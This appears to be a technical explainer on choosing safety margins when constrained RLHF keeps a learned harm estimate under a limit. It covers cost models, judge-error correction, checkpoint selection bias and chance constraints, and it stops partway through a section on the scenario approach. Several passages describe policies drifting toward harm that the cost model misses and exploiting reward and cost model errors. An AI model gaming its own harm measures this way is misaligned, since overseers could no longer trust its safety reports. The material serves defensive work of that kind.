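# How much safety margin to give a learned constraint that is only estimated

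## What a learned constraint is and why its limit needs a margin

A learned constraint is a limit on a quantity that a model trained on data has to predict, because nobody can measure it in full. In language model fine-tuning, that quantity is usually harm. The developer wants a model that is as helpful as possible and that produces harmful responses no more often than a stated limit allows. Nobody can read every response the model will write, so a second model estimates the harm, and training keeps that estimate under the limit. Because the estimate is sometimes wrong, a model trained right up to the stated limit will often exceed it. The margin is how much stricter the limit used in training is than the stated one. If the margin is too large, the model becomes less useful and refuses requests it could have answered.

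### Reward models, cost models and the constrained problem

Most fine-tuning of this kind builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict which response people will choose. The reward model gives each response a score, and the larger the difference between two scores, the more likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring response. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. In this setting, researchers call the language model the policy because they treat it as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses.

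A single score copes badly when help and harm pull apart. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer: a detailed answer follows the instruction better, and a refusal is safer. Their remedy was a separate cost model, whose score rises with the harm in a response, and a training problem that treats the two scores differently:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le b.$$

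Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the policy's response, $R$ and $C$ are the scores of the reward model and the cost model, $b$ is the limit, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and responses. Many versions, such as the one in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), also subtract a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, the model before the current fine-tuning. If the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, the expected cost is the violation rate, the fraction of responses that are harmful.

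### Safe RLHF and its hand-set offset

In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues at Peking University fine-tuned Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, over three rounds. The experiment is now dated, but its formulation is still in use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard constrained RLHF objective and takes its harm signal from a cost model that the Safe RLHF team released.

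Annotators first labeled each question and answer as safe or unsafe, where safe meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Splitting the judgments raised agreement between annotators from 61.65% for a single overall preference to 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Annotators still disagreed often, and a cost model trained on their labels inherits that disagreement.

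Dai and colleagues trained the cost model on the harm rankings and the safe/unsafe labels together. The model learns from the rankings which of two responses is more harmful. The labels set the zero point, so that positive scores mean unsafe and negative scores mean safe. A limit on the score needs this fixed reference point. When the team trained a model on the harm rankings alone, it matched the safety labels only 55.4% of the time, and no usable threshold separated safe responses from unsafe ones. With the labels included, the cost models from the three rounds classified between 84.5% and 95.6% of test responses correctly.

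The team would have liked every single response to score at or below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they constrained the average instead and added a constant $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0.$$

The average score therefore has to stay at or below $-d$. The appendix lists this threshold as 0 in the first round and −3 in the second and third, so the offset $d$ is 0, 3 and 3. Since zero is the boundary between safe and unsafe, the offset gives a margin of three points on the cost model's scale in the second and third rounds. Dai and colleagues introduce it to control the probability of harmful responses. They list its values among the learning rates and batch sizes and do not derive them from any measurement of the cost model's error, so the size of the margin is a judgment call.

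A margin of three points is also hard to interpret. Under the cost model's own probability formula, a single response that scores −3 has about a 5% chance of being more harmful than a borderline one. But a set of responses can average −3 and still include a harmful one, for example when nine score −4 and one scores +6.

Over the three rounds, the share of responses that human annotators flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This drop can't be attributed to the offset alone, because each round also brought new preference data and a new cost model, and from the second round on the team added prompts from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers). The pipeline as a whole worked on that evaluation set, but the result doesn't show whether 3 was a good offset.

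Papers use $d$ differently. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the same constraint as expected cost at most $d$, so raising $d$ loosens the constraint there but tightens it in the original notation.

### How the Lagrange multiplier brings training to the limit

Safe RLHF enforces its constraint with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a number that sets how heavily cost counts against reward. Training solves

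$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \left[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $J_R$ is the expected reward and $J_C$ is the expected cost plus the offset. The algorithm alternates between two updates. One changes the policy to raise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. The other changes the multiplier by the rule $\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \lambda_k J_C(\theta_k)$, with $\alpha$ a step size. While the policy violates the constraint, $J_C$ is positive and $\lambda$ rises, so the next policy updates put more weight on reducing harm. Once the policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare, $\lambda$ falls and reward takes over again.

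The obvious alternative is to fix the weight in advance. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme ones improved one objective but worsened the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adaptive multiplier. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain that a fixed weight is awkward because it sets a rate of exchange between two objectives, and the resulting level of harm is a by-product. They compared the approaches on a small classification task in which the average predicted probability of one class had to reach at least 70%. The multiplier method settled at 70% across a broad range of step sizes, but none of the fixed weights they tried did.

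That precision is attractive to someone who has to meet a stated limit, but it also makes a margin necessary. As long as slightly more harm brings slightly more reward, the multiplier lets the estimated cost rise to the limit. Any error in the estimate then determines whether the true cost is above or below the limit.

### True cost, expected score and sample average

It helps to separate three numbers that people loosely call "the cost" of a policy.

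- The true cost is the average harm that careful judges would find if they could read everything the policy would write in use.
- The cost model's expected score is the average that the cost model would give to those same responses.
- The sample average is the mean score over the finite batch that somebody actually generated and scored.

Only the sample average is ever available during training. In Safe RLHF it takes the form of a moving average of recent cost model outputs, and the multiplier responds to that. Scoring more responses brings the sample average closer to the cost model's expected score. It does nothing about the distance between the expected score and the true cost, which comes from mistakes in the cost model itself. (Each of these gaps has several sources.)

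*Safety as a Budget* (2026) gives a recent case of the second problem, in models that handle both images and text. An off-the-shelf scorer gave the multiplier a biased estimate of the harm level, and this bias determined the multiplier's behavior more than the chosen limit did. The proposed repair uses a few hundred labelled responses to correct the scorer's level. Harm on held-out data fell to 4.8%, compared with 8.9% under standard training with no safety budget. Part of that reduction came from a separate fix to the training algorithm, which had been cancelling the multiplier before it could affect the policy.

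A developer might accept harmful responses at most 5% of the time. After fine-tuning, the developer samples 1,000 responses to prompts kept out of training and finds 35 harmful ones. The observed rate of 3.5% is below the limit, but it is a sample average, and another 1,000 responses would give a somewhat different count. The count itself may also be wrong. If the cost model did the counting, and it misses three in every ten harmful responses while raising no false alarms, then the sample really contains 50 harmful responses, which puts the rate in the sample right at the 5% limit.

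### Why stopping at the limit fails about half the time

Suppose now that the developer sets no margin and trains until the estimate equals the limit. Write $J$ for the true cost and $\hat J = J + e$ for the estimate, where the error $e$ is as likely to be positive as negative. Training stops at $\hat J = b$, so the true cost is $J = b - e$. It exceeds the limit exactly when $e$ is negative, which happens with probability one half. In the running example, this developer would stop at 50 harmful responses in 1,000 and have roughly even odds of a true rate above 5%. (The "half" refers to repeated training runs. It does not mean that half of the responses are harmful.)

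Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) proved a version of this in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*. They showed that when a model is trained to keep the average of a constraint function over $n$ samples at or below zero, the probability that it breaks the true constraint approaches one half as $n$ grows. More data makes the overshoot smaller but not rarer, since the typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The proof needs smooth functions, a constraint that actually limits the solution, and a unique best solution, which a large neural network is unlikely to have. It also assumes the constraint function is known, so the theorem covers sampling error but not the errors of a cost model.

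If the most helpful policy is already well under the limit, the constraint doesn't affect which policy is chosen, and small errors in estimating it do no damage. Lam and Qian (2019), in *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty*, make this point and add that nobody knows beforehand whether this is so. They conclude that any reasonable confidence of meeting the constraint requires a safety margin on top of the best estimate.

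Even odds may well be too optimistic, because the error may not stay symmetric under optimisation. Two policies can have the same estimated cost even though one is more harmful, because the cost model misses its kind of harm. If the missed harm also earns reward, training will favour that policy. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, describe the same effect in engineering problems, where optimisers systematically exploit small errors in a learned constraint. In one test, they minimised the operating cost of a chemical reactor, using a model trained on 1,000 noisy simulated points to predict whether the reactor would yield enough product. Across 100 versions of the problem, the standard methods, which rely on a single trained model, never reached the target of 90% truly acceptable designs, whichever type of model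 they used. A reactor is very different from a chatbot, but Dai and colleagues similarly warn that prolonged training against the same reward and cost models easily leads the policy to exploit the models' errors. They chose among saved versions of the policy partly to avoid this.

### What a margin does, and two meanings of "slack"

With a margin $m$, training aims for $\hat J = b - m$, and the true cost exceeds the limit only if the estimate is too low by more than $m$. If the error is normally distributed around zero, a margin of one standard deviation cuts the chance of exceeding the limit from 50% to about 16%. The chance is higher if the cost model consistently underestimates the cost, because the margin must then offset this bias as well as the random error.

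Margins also worsen the objective. The method that Ovalle and colleagues propose reached its 90% target, but its objective was about 7% worse on average than that of rival heuristics. According to Lam and Qian, a solution with no allowance for uncertainty very likely breaks the true constraint, while an unlimited allowance makes the solution extremely conservative.

Optimisation researchers often use the word "slack" in this area, but with two opposite meanings. In linear programming, slack is the unused room between a quantity and its limit, so more slack means more safety. Ramirez and colleagues use it this way when they write that the multiplier decreases once a constraint is "satisfied with slack". *Everywhere Learning* (2026) instead uses a slack variable to permit violations of the original constraints, so more slack means less safety. Xue and colleagues call the same added term both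 a "margin" and a "slack term".

Margin is the safer word, and it means room the developer planned. A developer who sets training to hold the estimated rate at 3.5% under a 5% limit has a margin of 1.5 percentage points. If the developer had enforced 5% and happened to measure 3.5%, the same 1.5 points would be unused room.

### Four families of method

The underlying problem is older than language models. *Chance-Constrained Programming*, by Abraham Charnes and William Cooper (1959), dealt with planning over time under uncertainty. Learned constraints came later, from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and resource allocation. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (Fang and Serra, 2026) traces the use of neural networks in constraint learning to work from 2011 and 2017, in which a trained network stands in for an unknown part of an optimisation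 problem, such as the resources a plan will consume. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (Maragno and Wiberg, 2021) applied the idea to food aid and chemotherapy, and allowed for error by requiring a plan to satisfy several trained models at once.

Four families of methods now improve on a hand-picked offset. Chance constraints limit how often harm may exceed a threshold, whereas the constrained problem above limits only average harm. Pessimistic estimates, from offline reinforcement learning (learning from a fixed set of data), replace the best guess of the cost with a higher one where data is thin. The conservative variant in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) similarly tightens its constraint. Confidence bounds use a held-out sample to set a ceiling that the true cost exceeds only with a small chosen probability. *Reinforcement Learning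 from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses them because Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that its constraint is met. Conformal risk control leaves the trained model unchanged and uses a calibration set (labelled data kept out of training) to choose a filtering threshold that keeps the expected loss below a chosen level.

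## List the errors the margin has to cover

None of these four families protects against everything that can make an estimate of harm too low. Before choosing among them, a developer needs an error budget that lists each way the estimate can be wrong and its size in percentage points. The budget should cover five errors: sampling noise, mistakes by the cost model or judge, luck in picking the best of many checkpoints, training that moves the policy to where the cost model is wrong, and prompts that change after deployment. These errors differ most in whether more data makes them smaller.

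### Sampling noise

The harm count varies from one sample of responses to the next. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ independent responses, the typical size of this variation, the standard error, is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. For 35 harmful responses in 1,000 that is 0.58 percentage points. More data does shrink this error, but slowly: halving it takes 4,000 responses. (Confidence bounds, which a later section covers, turn it into a ceiling on the true rate.)

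The formula assumes that the responses are independent. Ten responses to each of 100 prompts give the developer less information than one response to each of 1,000, because responses to the same prompt tend to be harmful or harmless together.

### Errors of the cost model or judge

People rarely read all 1,000 responses. An LLM judge, a language model that labels each response harmful or harmless, usually counts the harmful ones. A cost model can also count them once the developer picks a score above which a response is treated as harmful.

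Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Sensitivity ($Se$) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and specificity ($Sp$) is the share of harmless responses that it passes. If the true violation rate is $r$, the flagged rate $f$ is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

$$f = r \cdot Se + (1-r)(1-Sp).$$

Solving for $r$ gives the standard correction:

$$r = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

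Rogan and Gladen published a method for correcting estimates from imperfect screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose a judge produced the 35 flags in the running example. If its sensitivity is 85% and its specificity 98.5%, the true rate is 0.020/0.835, or 2.4%. About 20 of the flags are correct, 15 are false alarms, and the judge missed 4 harmful responses. If its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity 99.5%, the same 35 flags imply a true rate of 0.030/0.595, or 5.0%. About 30 flags are correct and 5 are false alarms, but the judge missed 20 harmful responses. So with the same 3.5% reading, the true rate is well under the limit for the first judge and just over it for the second (5.04% before rounding).

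*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula in reverse to convert the true limit into a limit on the judge's flagged rate. A true limit of 5% becomes a flagged rate of 5.7% for the first judge and 3.5% for the second. This form is useful during training, when only the flagged rate is available.

To measure sensitivity and specificity, the developer has people label a calibration set and compares their labels with the judge's. When harm is rare, specificity needs most of the labelling effort. For the first judge, a one-point error in specificity moves the corrected rate by about 1.2 points, while a ten-point error in sensitivity moves it by about 0.3. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a labelling budget, the calibration set here would contain roughly nine harmless responses for every harmful one.

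With too few labels, the correction can do more harm than leaving the raw rate alone. Feng and colleagues describe a test that used 25 labelled tweets and estimated the judge's false-alarm rate at 53%. That estimate raised a 30% limit to 67% on the judge's scale, and a classifier with a true error rate of 41% passed, even though the test allowed for the small calibration set.

### How well people and judges agree about harm

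A judge's sensitivity and specificity are measured against human labels, and people disagree about harm. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had two annotators label the same 1,050 responses. The annotators agreed on 92.6% of them, but one flagged 161 and the other 103. If that ratio held in the running example, a model with a 3.5% violation rate by the second annotator's standard would have a 5.5% rate by the first's. More labels won't close this gap, so the developer has to write down what counts as harm and decide whose label to use when annotators disagree.

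Agreement is lower on borderline cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.55 in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), where people rated prompts that a strong safety classifier had got wrong. In *BabelSafe* (2026), individual annotators matched the benchmark's safety labels 81.6% of the time overall, but 72.6% on responses near the boundary of a rule.

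Automated judges also disagree with one another, so using them doesn't solve the problem. Kappa between pairs of safety judges ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026). In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of the samples in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset.

Published counts are enough to calculate sensitivity and specificity directly for three harm judges. One is the judge that Mishra and colleagues used. The other two come from *SARSteer* (2025), on models that take audio input, and *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), on agents that store notes from earlier tasks.

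| Study | Human labels for comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | First annotator | 86% | 97% |
| Mishra and colleagues | Second annotator | 91% | 93% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 responses | 98% | 86% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | Responses without memory | 95% | 95% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | Responses with memory | 99% | 83% |

These judges raise many false alarms. One with a specificity of 86% would flag 14% of the responses of a completely harmless model, so its raw flagged rate could never show that a model meets a 5% limit. Other judges tend to miss violations instead. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models against human rights standards, one judge missed 14 to 20 violations for each false alarm when given no examples. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge errs on the side of caution.

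It is also unsafe to borrow error rates from a paper. With the second annotator's labels as the standard, the judge in Mishra and colleagues' study flags 7% of harmless responses. Correcting a flagged rate of 3.5% for that error rate gives a negative true rate. The likely cause is the audit sample. The judge flagged 15.5% of it but only 3.7% of the full corpus, so the sample probably also had a larger share of harmless responses that look harmful. The developer should estimate specificity from harmless responses drawn at random from their own test.

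Training a judge on local labels helps a lot. Before fine-tuning, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 caught 45% of the harmful responses in that corpus, and 17% of its flags were correct. After fine-tuning on the corpus, it caught 88%, and 75% of its flags were correct. However, the LLM judge supplied the labels for both training and scoring.

### Selection among many checkpoints

Fine-tuning produces many saved versions of a policy, called checkpoints, and developers often keep the one with the best test score. On average, that score is better than the checkpoint's true performance, even if each checkpoint's score is unbiased. A checkpoint can show a low harm rate because it is safe or because its test sample happened to contain few harmful responses, and choosing the lowest rate favors both safe checkpoints and lucky ones. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's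 curse*.

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true violation rate of 4.5%, and the developer tests each on its own 1,000 responses. The standard error of each measured rate is 0.66 percentage points. The lowest of ten normally distributed errors is, on average, 1.54 standard errors below zero. So the safest-looking checkpoint will have a measured rate of about 3.5%, one point below its true rate.

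The curse is weaker when the candidates really differ, because those differences then determine the ranking. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper replaced some faulty simulation figures but confirmed this pattern. The curse is also weaker when the candidates share errors. If ten checkpoints answer the same unusually easy prompts, all ten look safer than they are, but the prompts don't affect which one is chosen.

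Two recent experiments measured the effect on accuracy, and the same statistics apply to harm. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used half of the test questions to pick the most accurate checkpoint in each of 75 training runs. The selected checkpoints beat the final ones by 1.33 points on those questions and by 0.05 points on the other half. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, let models rewrite their own instructions and keep whatever scored better. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high when the loop used 16 test items, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

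More test data therefore shrinks this error, and the developer can remove it on average by picking a checkpoint with one set of responses and estimating its harm rate with another. The second estimate still has sampling noise. In Hu and Tang's loops, 64 unused items removed the average bias but left single estimates about 6 points off. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that adjusts each estimate using prior expectations, so that an unusually good estimate counts for less.

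*When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) describes one situation where the bias is useful. When a later update is compared with a checkpoint selected this way, the checkpoint's inflated score sets a high bar, so fewer bad updates are accepted as improvements. The bias gives no such protection against a fixed limit, because the inflated score is then the one that has to pass. Choosing the judge is also a selection, and Feng and colleagues advise doing it on separate data.

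### Optimisation towards the cost model's mistakes

Selection chooses among a handful of finished policies, whereas training makes thousands of small changes, each guided by the cost model's score. This is how the policy drifts towards harm that the cost model misses, and more scores from the same cost model don't reveal the drift. (A later section gives evidence that this happens.)

The correction is wrong when the judge's error rates change but the developer keeps using the old ones. If the first judge's sensitivity fell from 85% to 50% on the new policy's responses, a flagged rate of 3.5% would mean a true rate of 4.1%, but the developer would still calculate 2.4%. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when harm becomes more or less common, but only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

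A judge's error rates often change between the outputs used to validate it and the outputs it later scores. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, the same judge read answers to the same prompts, and its specificity dropped from 95% to 83% once the agents used their memory. Correcting with the old error rates would have turned a true rate of 5% into an estimate of about 18%, which at least errs on the side of caution. The correction divides any mismatch in error rates by $Se + Sp - 1$, so a weak judge magnifies the mismatch. For a judge marking answers to biology questions in Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), this denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Harm judges can fall close to chance on outputs unlike those used to validate them, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found with adversarial attacks.

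Human labels are also less reliable for some models' responses than for others. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), agreement between raters, on a scale similar to kappa, was 0.82 for one model and 0.53 for another.

People can measure this error directly by labeling responses from the new policy. The sample must include responses that the judge passed, because those contain all the harm it missed. This takes many labels. In the running example, people would find about one harmful response among 200 that the first judge passed, and about four among 200 that the second judge passed.

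Old human labels can also help if the new policy is close to the reference policy. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) weights each labelled response by how much more likely the new policy is to write it than the reference policy. A response that has become 50 times as likely counts 50 times, so a few labels can dominate the estimate once the policies differ more. The old labels also don't cover kinds of response that the reference policy never wrote.

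More preference data shrinks the part of the error that comes from having too few labels. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives confidence intervals for a learned reward score and shows that the loss from choosing by the lower end of the interval shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. If a cost model's features leave out some kind of harm, extra labels of the usual sort won't correct the omission.

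### Changed prompts after deployment

A fixed policy can break its limit when its users change. Suppose 90% of test prompts are ordinary, with a violation rate of 1%, and 10% are risky, with a rate of 26%. The overall violation rate is 3.5%. If the risky share doubles after release, the overall rate rises to 6%.

Harm tends to be concentrated like this. Mishra and colleagues gave seven models 6,000 prompts, and only 509 of the prompts drew a harmful response from any model. The judge's errors also depend on the prompts. In *IndicSafe* (2026), agreement between the judge and humans, measured by kappa, was 0.71 for harmful instructions and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges did worse on advice in regulated fields such as finance than on explicit harm such as violence.

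More data from before the release doesn't reduce this error. Reweighting doesn't remove it either, because Prinster and colleagues assume that the prompts stay the same. Before release, the developer can roughly estimate the error's size by breaking down the test results by category and recalculating the total for other plausible mixes of categories. After release, the developer can measure it on a random sample of recent conversations labeled by humans.

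### Combine the parts into one margin

The safest way to combine the errors is to split the failure probability among them. Suppose the developer accepts a 5% chance of approving a model that is over the limit, and there are five errors. The developer sizes a margin for each error so that the error has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it, then adds the five margins. The chance that at least one error exceeds its margin is at most 5%, however the errors depend on each other. The same split works for selecting among ten checkpoints, where each can be tested against the limit with a failure probability of 0.5%.

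The drawback is that margins pile up. Five margins of one point each use up the whole of a 5% limit, although it would be very bad luck for all five errors to reach their extremes together. If the errors are independent, random and centred on zero, the developer can combine their standard errors by root-sum-square instead:

$$m = z\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}$$

If the combined error is normally distributed, $z$ is 1.645 for a failure probability of 5%. Lee and colleagues' confidence interval has this form, with separate terms for the test sample, the sensitivity and the specificity.

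Whether the errors are combined by root-sum-square or by adding can decide whether a model passes. Suppose the first judge's error rates were estimated from 100 harmful and 500 harmless responses. On the scale of the corrected rate, sampling noise has a standard error of 0.70 points, and the uncertainty in the judge's error rates contributes 0.64. Root-sum-square gives a margin of 1.6 points and an upper estimate of 4.0%. Splitting the 5% evenly between the two errors and adding their margins gives 2.6 points and an upper estimate just above 5.0%. Root-sum-square is justified here because the test responses and the calibration set are separate samples.

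Simulation can also produce the interval without a formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the judge correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. It redraws the papers and the judge's error rates 10,000 times, recalculates the corrected rate each time, and takes the interval from the results.

Errors with a common cause can't be combined by root-sum-square. Selection, for example, exploits sampling noise, so the two errors are not independent if they come from the same responses. Optimisation and changed prompts usually push the true rate in one direction and have no known standard error, so the developer has to add a separate allowance for them. In the example, the upper estimate of 4.0% leaves one percentage point for both.

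The table below matches the errors to methods. It omits chance constraints because they change which quantity the limit applies to, and all five errors can affect that quantity too.

| Error | Does more data shrink it? | Method that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Yes, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Confidence bounds; conformal risk control has its own small-sample allowance |
| Cost model or judge error | Human labels shrink the uncertainty about error rates, but not disagreement over what counts as harm | Judge-error correction, or human labels in place of the judge's |
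| Selection among checkpoints | Yes, and a fresh sample removes the average bias | A confidence bound on fresh responses, or a split failure probability |
| Optimisation towards the cost model's mistakes | Only new human labels that cover the new policy's responses | Pessimistic estimates during training, then a human-labelled test of the trained model |
| Changed prompts | Only data from recent prompts | None of the four families by default; fresh labels, recalibration and an added allowance |

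## Decide whether to limit the average or the rare case

Before sizing a margin, the developer has to decide which quantity the limit applies to. Safe RLHF limits the average score of the cost model, whereas the running example limits how often a response is harmful. Optimisation researchers call a limit on how often a cost may exceed a threshold a chance constraint:

$$\Pr\left(C(x,y) \le \tau\right) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

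Here $\tau$ is the threshold for a single response, and the risk tolerance $\alpha$ is the violation rate the developer accepts. On Safe RLHF's scale, where positive scores mean unsafe, setting $\tau = 0$ and $\alpha = 5\%$ allows at most 5% of responses to be unsafe.

The two kinds of limit are the same when the cost is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. A reinforcement learning algorithm can train on such a cost, but it learns slowly because few responses differ from the rest. In the running example, only 35 of 1,000 responses would have a cost of 1. Developers tend to train on a graded score instead, because it carries more information about each response, but a limit on the average score no longer limits the number of harmful responses.

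### Why a limit on the average leaves the tail open

Suppose costs can't be negative, the average cost may be at most 0.1, and a response violates the threshold when its cost exceeds 1. If 9% of responses have a cost of 1.1 and the rest have a cost of 0, the average is 0.099, so the policy meets its average limit even though 9% of its responses violate the threshold. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that, in general, a policy can meet an average limit $\mu$ and still violate a threshold $\tau$ at any rate below $\mu/\tau$.

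If costs can't be negative, Markov's inequality limits the share of responses costing $\tau$ or more to at most the average cost divided by $\tau$, which is 10% here. Limiting the average to 0.05 would therefore guarantee a violation rate of 5% or less, but it would also reject a policy whose responses all cost 0.06, far below the threshold.

Safe RLHF's scores can be negative, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones, and a limit on the average doesn't cap the share of harmful responses. If half of the responses score −8 and half score +2, the average is −3. That meets the limit Dai and colleagues enforced in their second and third rounds, even though half of the responses are unsafe.

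### The margin depends on the spread of the costs

How far the average has to stay below the threshold depends on how widely the costs vary from one response to the next. Write $\mu$ for their average and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation. If the costs follow a normal distribution, the violation rate is $1-\Phi\left((\tau-\mu)/\sigma\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. This is at most 5% when $(\tau-\mu)/\sigma$ is at least 1.645, so the chance constraint becomes

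$$\mu + 1.645\,\sigma \le \tau.$$

The margin on the average is 1.645 standard deviations. The same factor appeared in the error budget, but there it multiplied a standard error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Here it multiplies the spread between individual responses, and more data doesn't reduce that. (Uncertainty about the average itself needs a further allowance, which a later section sizes.)

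Costs need not be normal. Cantelli's inequality gives a margin that works for any distribution with a known average and standard deviation. For any $t>0$ and $u \ge 0$,

$$\Pr(C-\mu \ge t) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(C-\mu+u)^2\right]}{(t+u)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2+u^2}{(t+u)^2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $u=\sigma^2/t$, where it equals $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+t^2)$. Setting that equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $t$ gives

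$$t = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}},$$

which is $4.36\,\sigma$ for $\alpha = 5\%$.

With a standard deviation of 2 and a threshold of 0, the average has to be below −3.3 if the costs are normal and below −8.7 if the shape of their distribution is unknown. With an average of −3, the violation rate would be 6.7% for normal costs and could be as high as 31% otherwise. So the hand-set offset in Safe RLHF could be nearly right or far too small, depending on the spread.

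The factor of 4.36 can't be reduced without further assumptions, because one distribution reaches it exactly. In the example, that distribution has 95% of responses scoring about −9.2 and 5% scoring 0. A policy that gives many nearly identical refusals and an occasional harmful answer might well be closer to this than to a bell curve. The formulas are therefore best for setting a target during training. Once responses exist, the developer can count the violations without assuming anything about the distribution's shape.

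### Conservative substitutes and CVaR

Another approach uses the individual costs instead of their average and spread. A chance constraint counts violations with a step function, which is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The step is flat on both sides, so a small improvement in a response's cost usually doesn't change the count, and the zero gradient gives a gradient-based optimiser no direction for improvement. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) replaces the step with a convex curve that never lies below it. If the curve's average value is at most $\alpha$, so is the violation rate. The substitute is conservative because it also rules out some solutions that meet the chance constraint.

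They also worked out which curve wastes least. A convex curve never lies below its own tangent, so the tightest choice is a straight ramp that equals 1 at the threshold and stops at zero:

$$\max\left(1+\frac{C-\tau}{t},\,0\right).$$

The scale $t$ sets how far below the threshold the ramp begins. With the best choice of $t$, the requirement becomes a limit on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst $\alpha$ share of cases:

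$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{s}\left\{s+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C-s,0)\right]\right\} \le \tau.$$

In the running example, the worst 5% of 1,000 responses are 50 responses. The chance constraint allows up to 50 harmful responses, so 35 would pass. Suppose those 35 score +4 each and the next 15 score −1 each. The worst 50 then average +2.5, well over a CVaR limit of 0. To bring the average down to 0, the other 15 would have to score about −9.3 each.

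This strictness can be unwanted, or it can be the reason to use CVaR. A chance constraint treats a score of +0.1 and a score of +10 alike, so a policy can pass it by swapping many mild violations for fewer severe ones. CVaR rises with severity, which blocks that trade. For normally distributed costs, the margin grows moderately, from 1.645 to 2.06 standard deviations, and the average in the example has to be below −4.1. If the developer knows only the average and the standard deviation, CVaR requires no extra margin. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2022), in *Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constraints*, cite a proof that the worst-case CVaR limit is then equivalent to the worst-case chance constraint, so the factor of 4.36 applies to both.

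Stanford's lecture slides *Chance Constrained Optimization* illustrate how much limiting the rare case can reduce the objective. In their example, ten constraints on five decision variables must all hold at once in at least 90% of cases. A solution based on average values met them all in 3% of 10,000 validation cases. Solutions based on two conservative substitutes for the 90% requirement met them all in 96%, but the objective being maximized fell from 7.98 to 3.60 and 3.43. Part of that loss was needed to reach 90%, and the rest came from overshooting the target by six points.

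### Why the scenario approach doesn't work for network weights

In the scenario approach, the developer draws $N$ random cases and looks for the best solution that satisfies the constraint in all of them. If $N$ is large enough, the solution will probably also satisfy the constraint in all but a share $\alpha$ of new cases. The approach doesn't need a curve or any assumption about the distribution.

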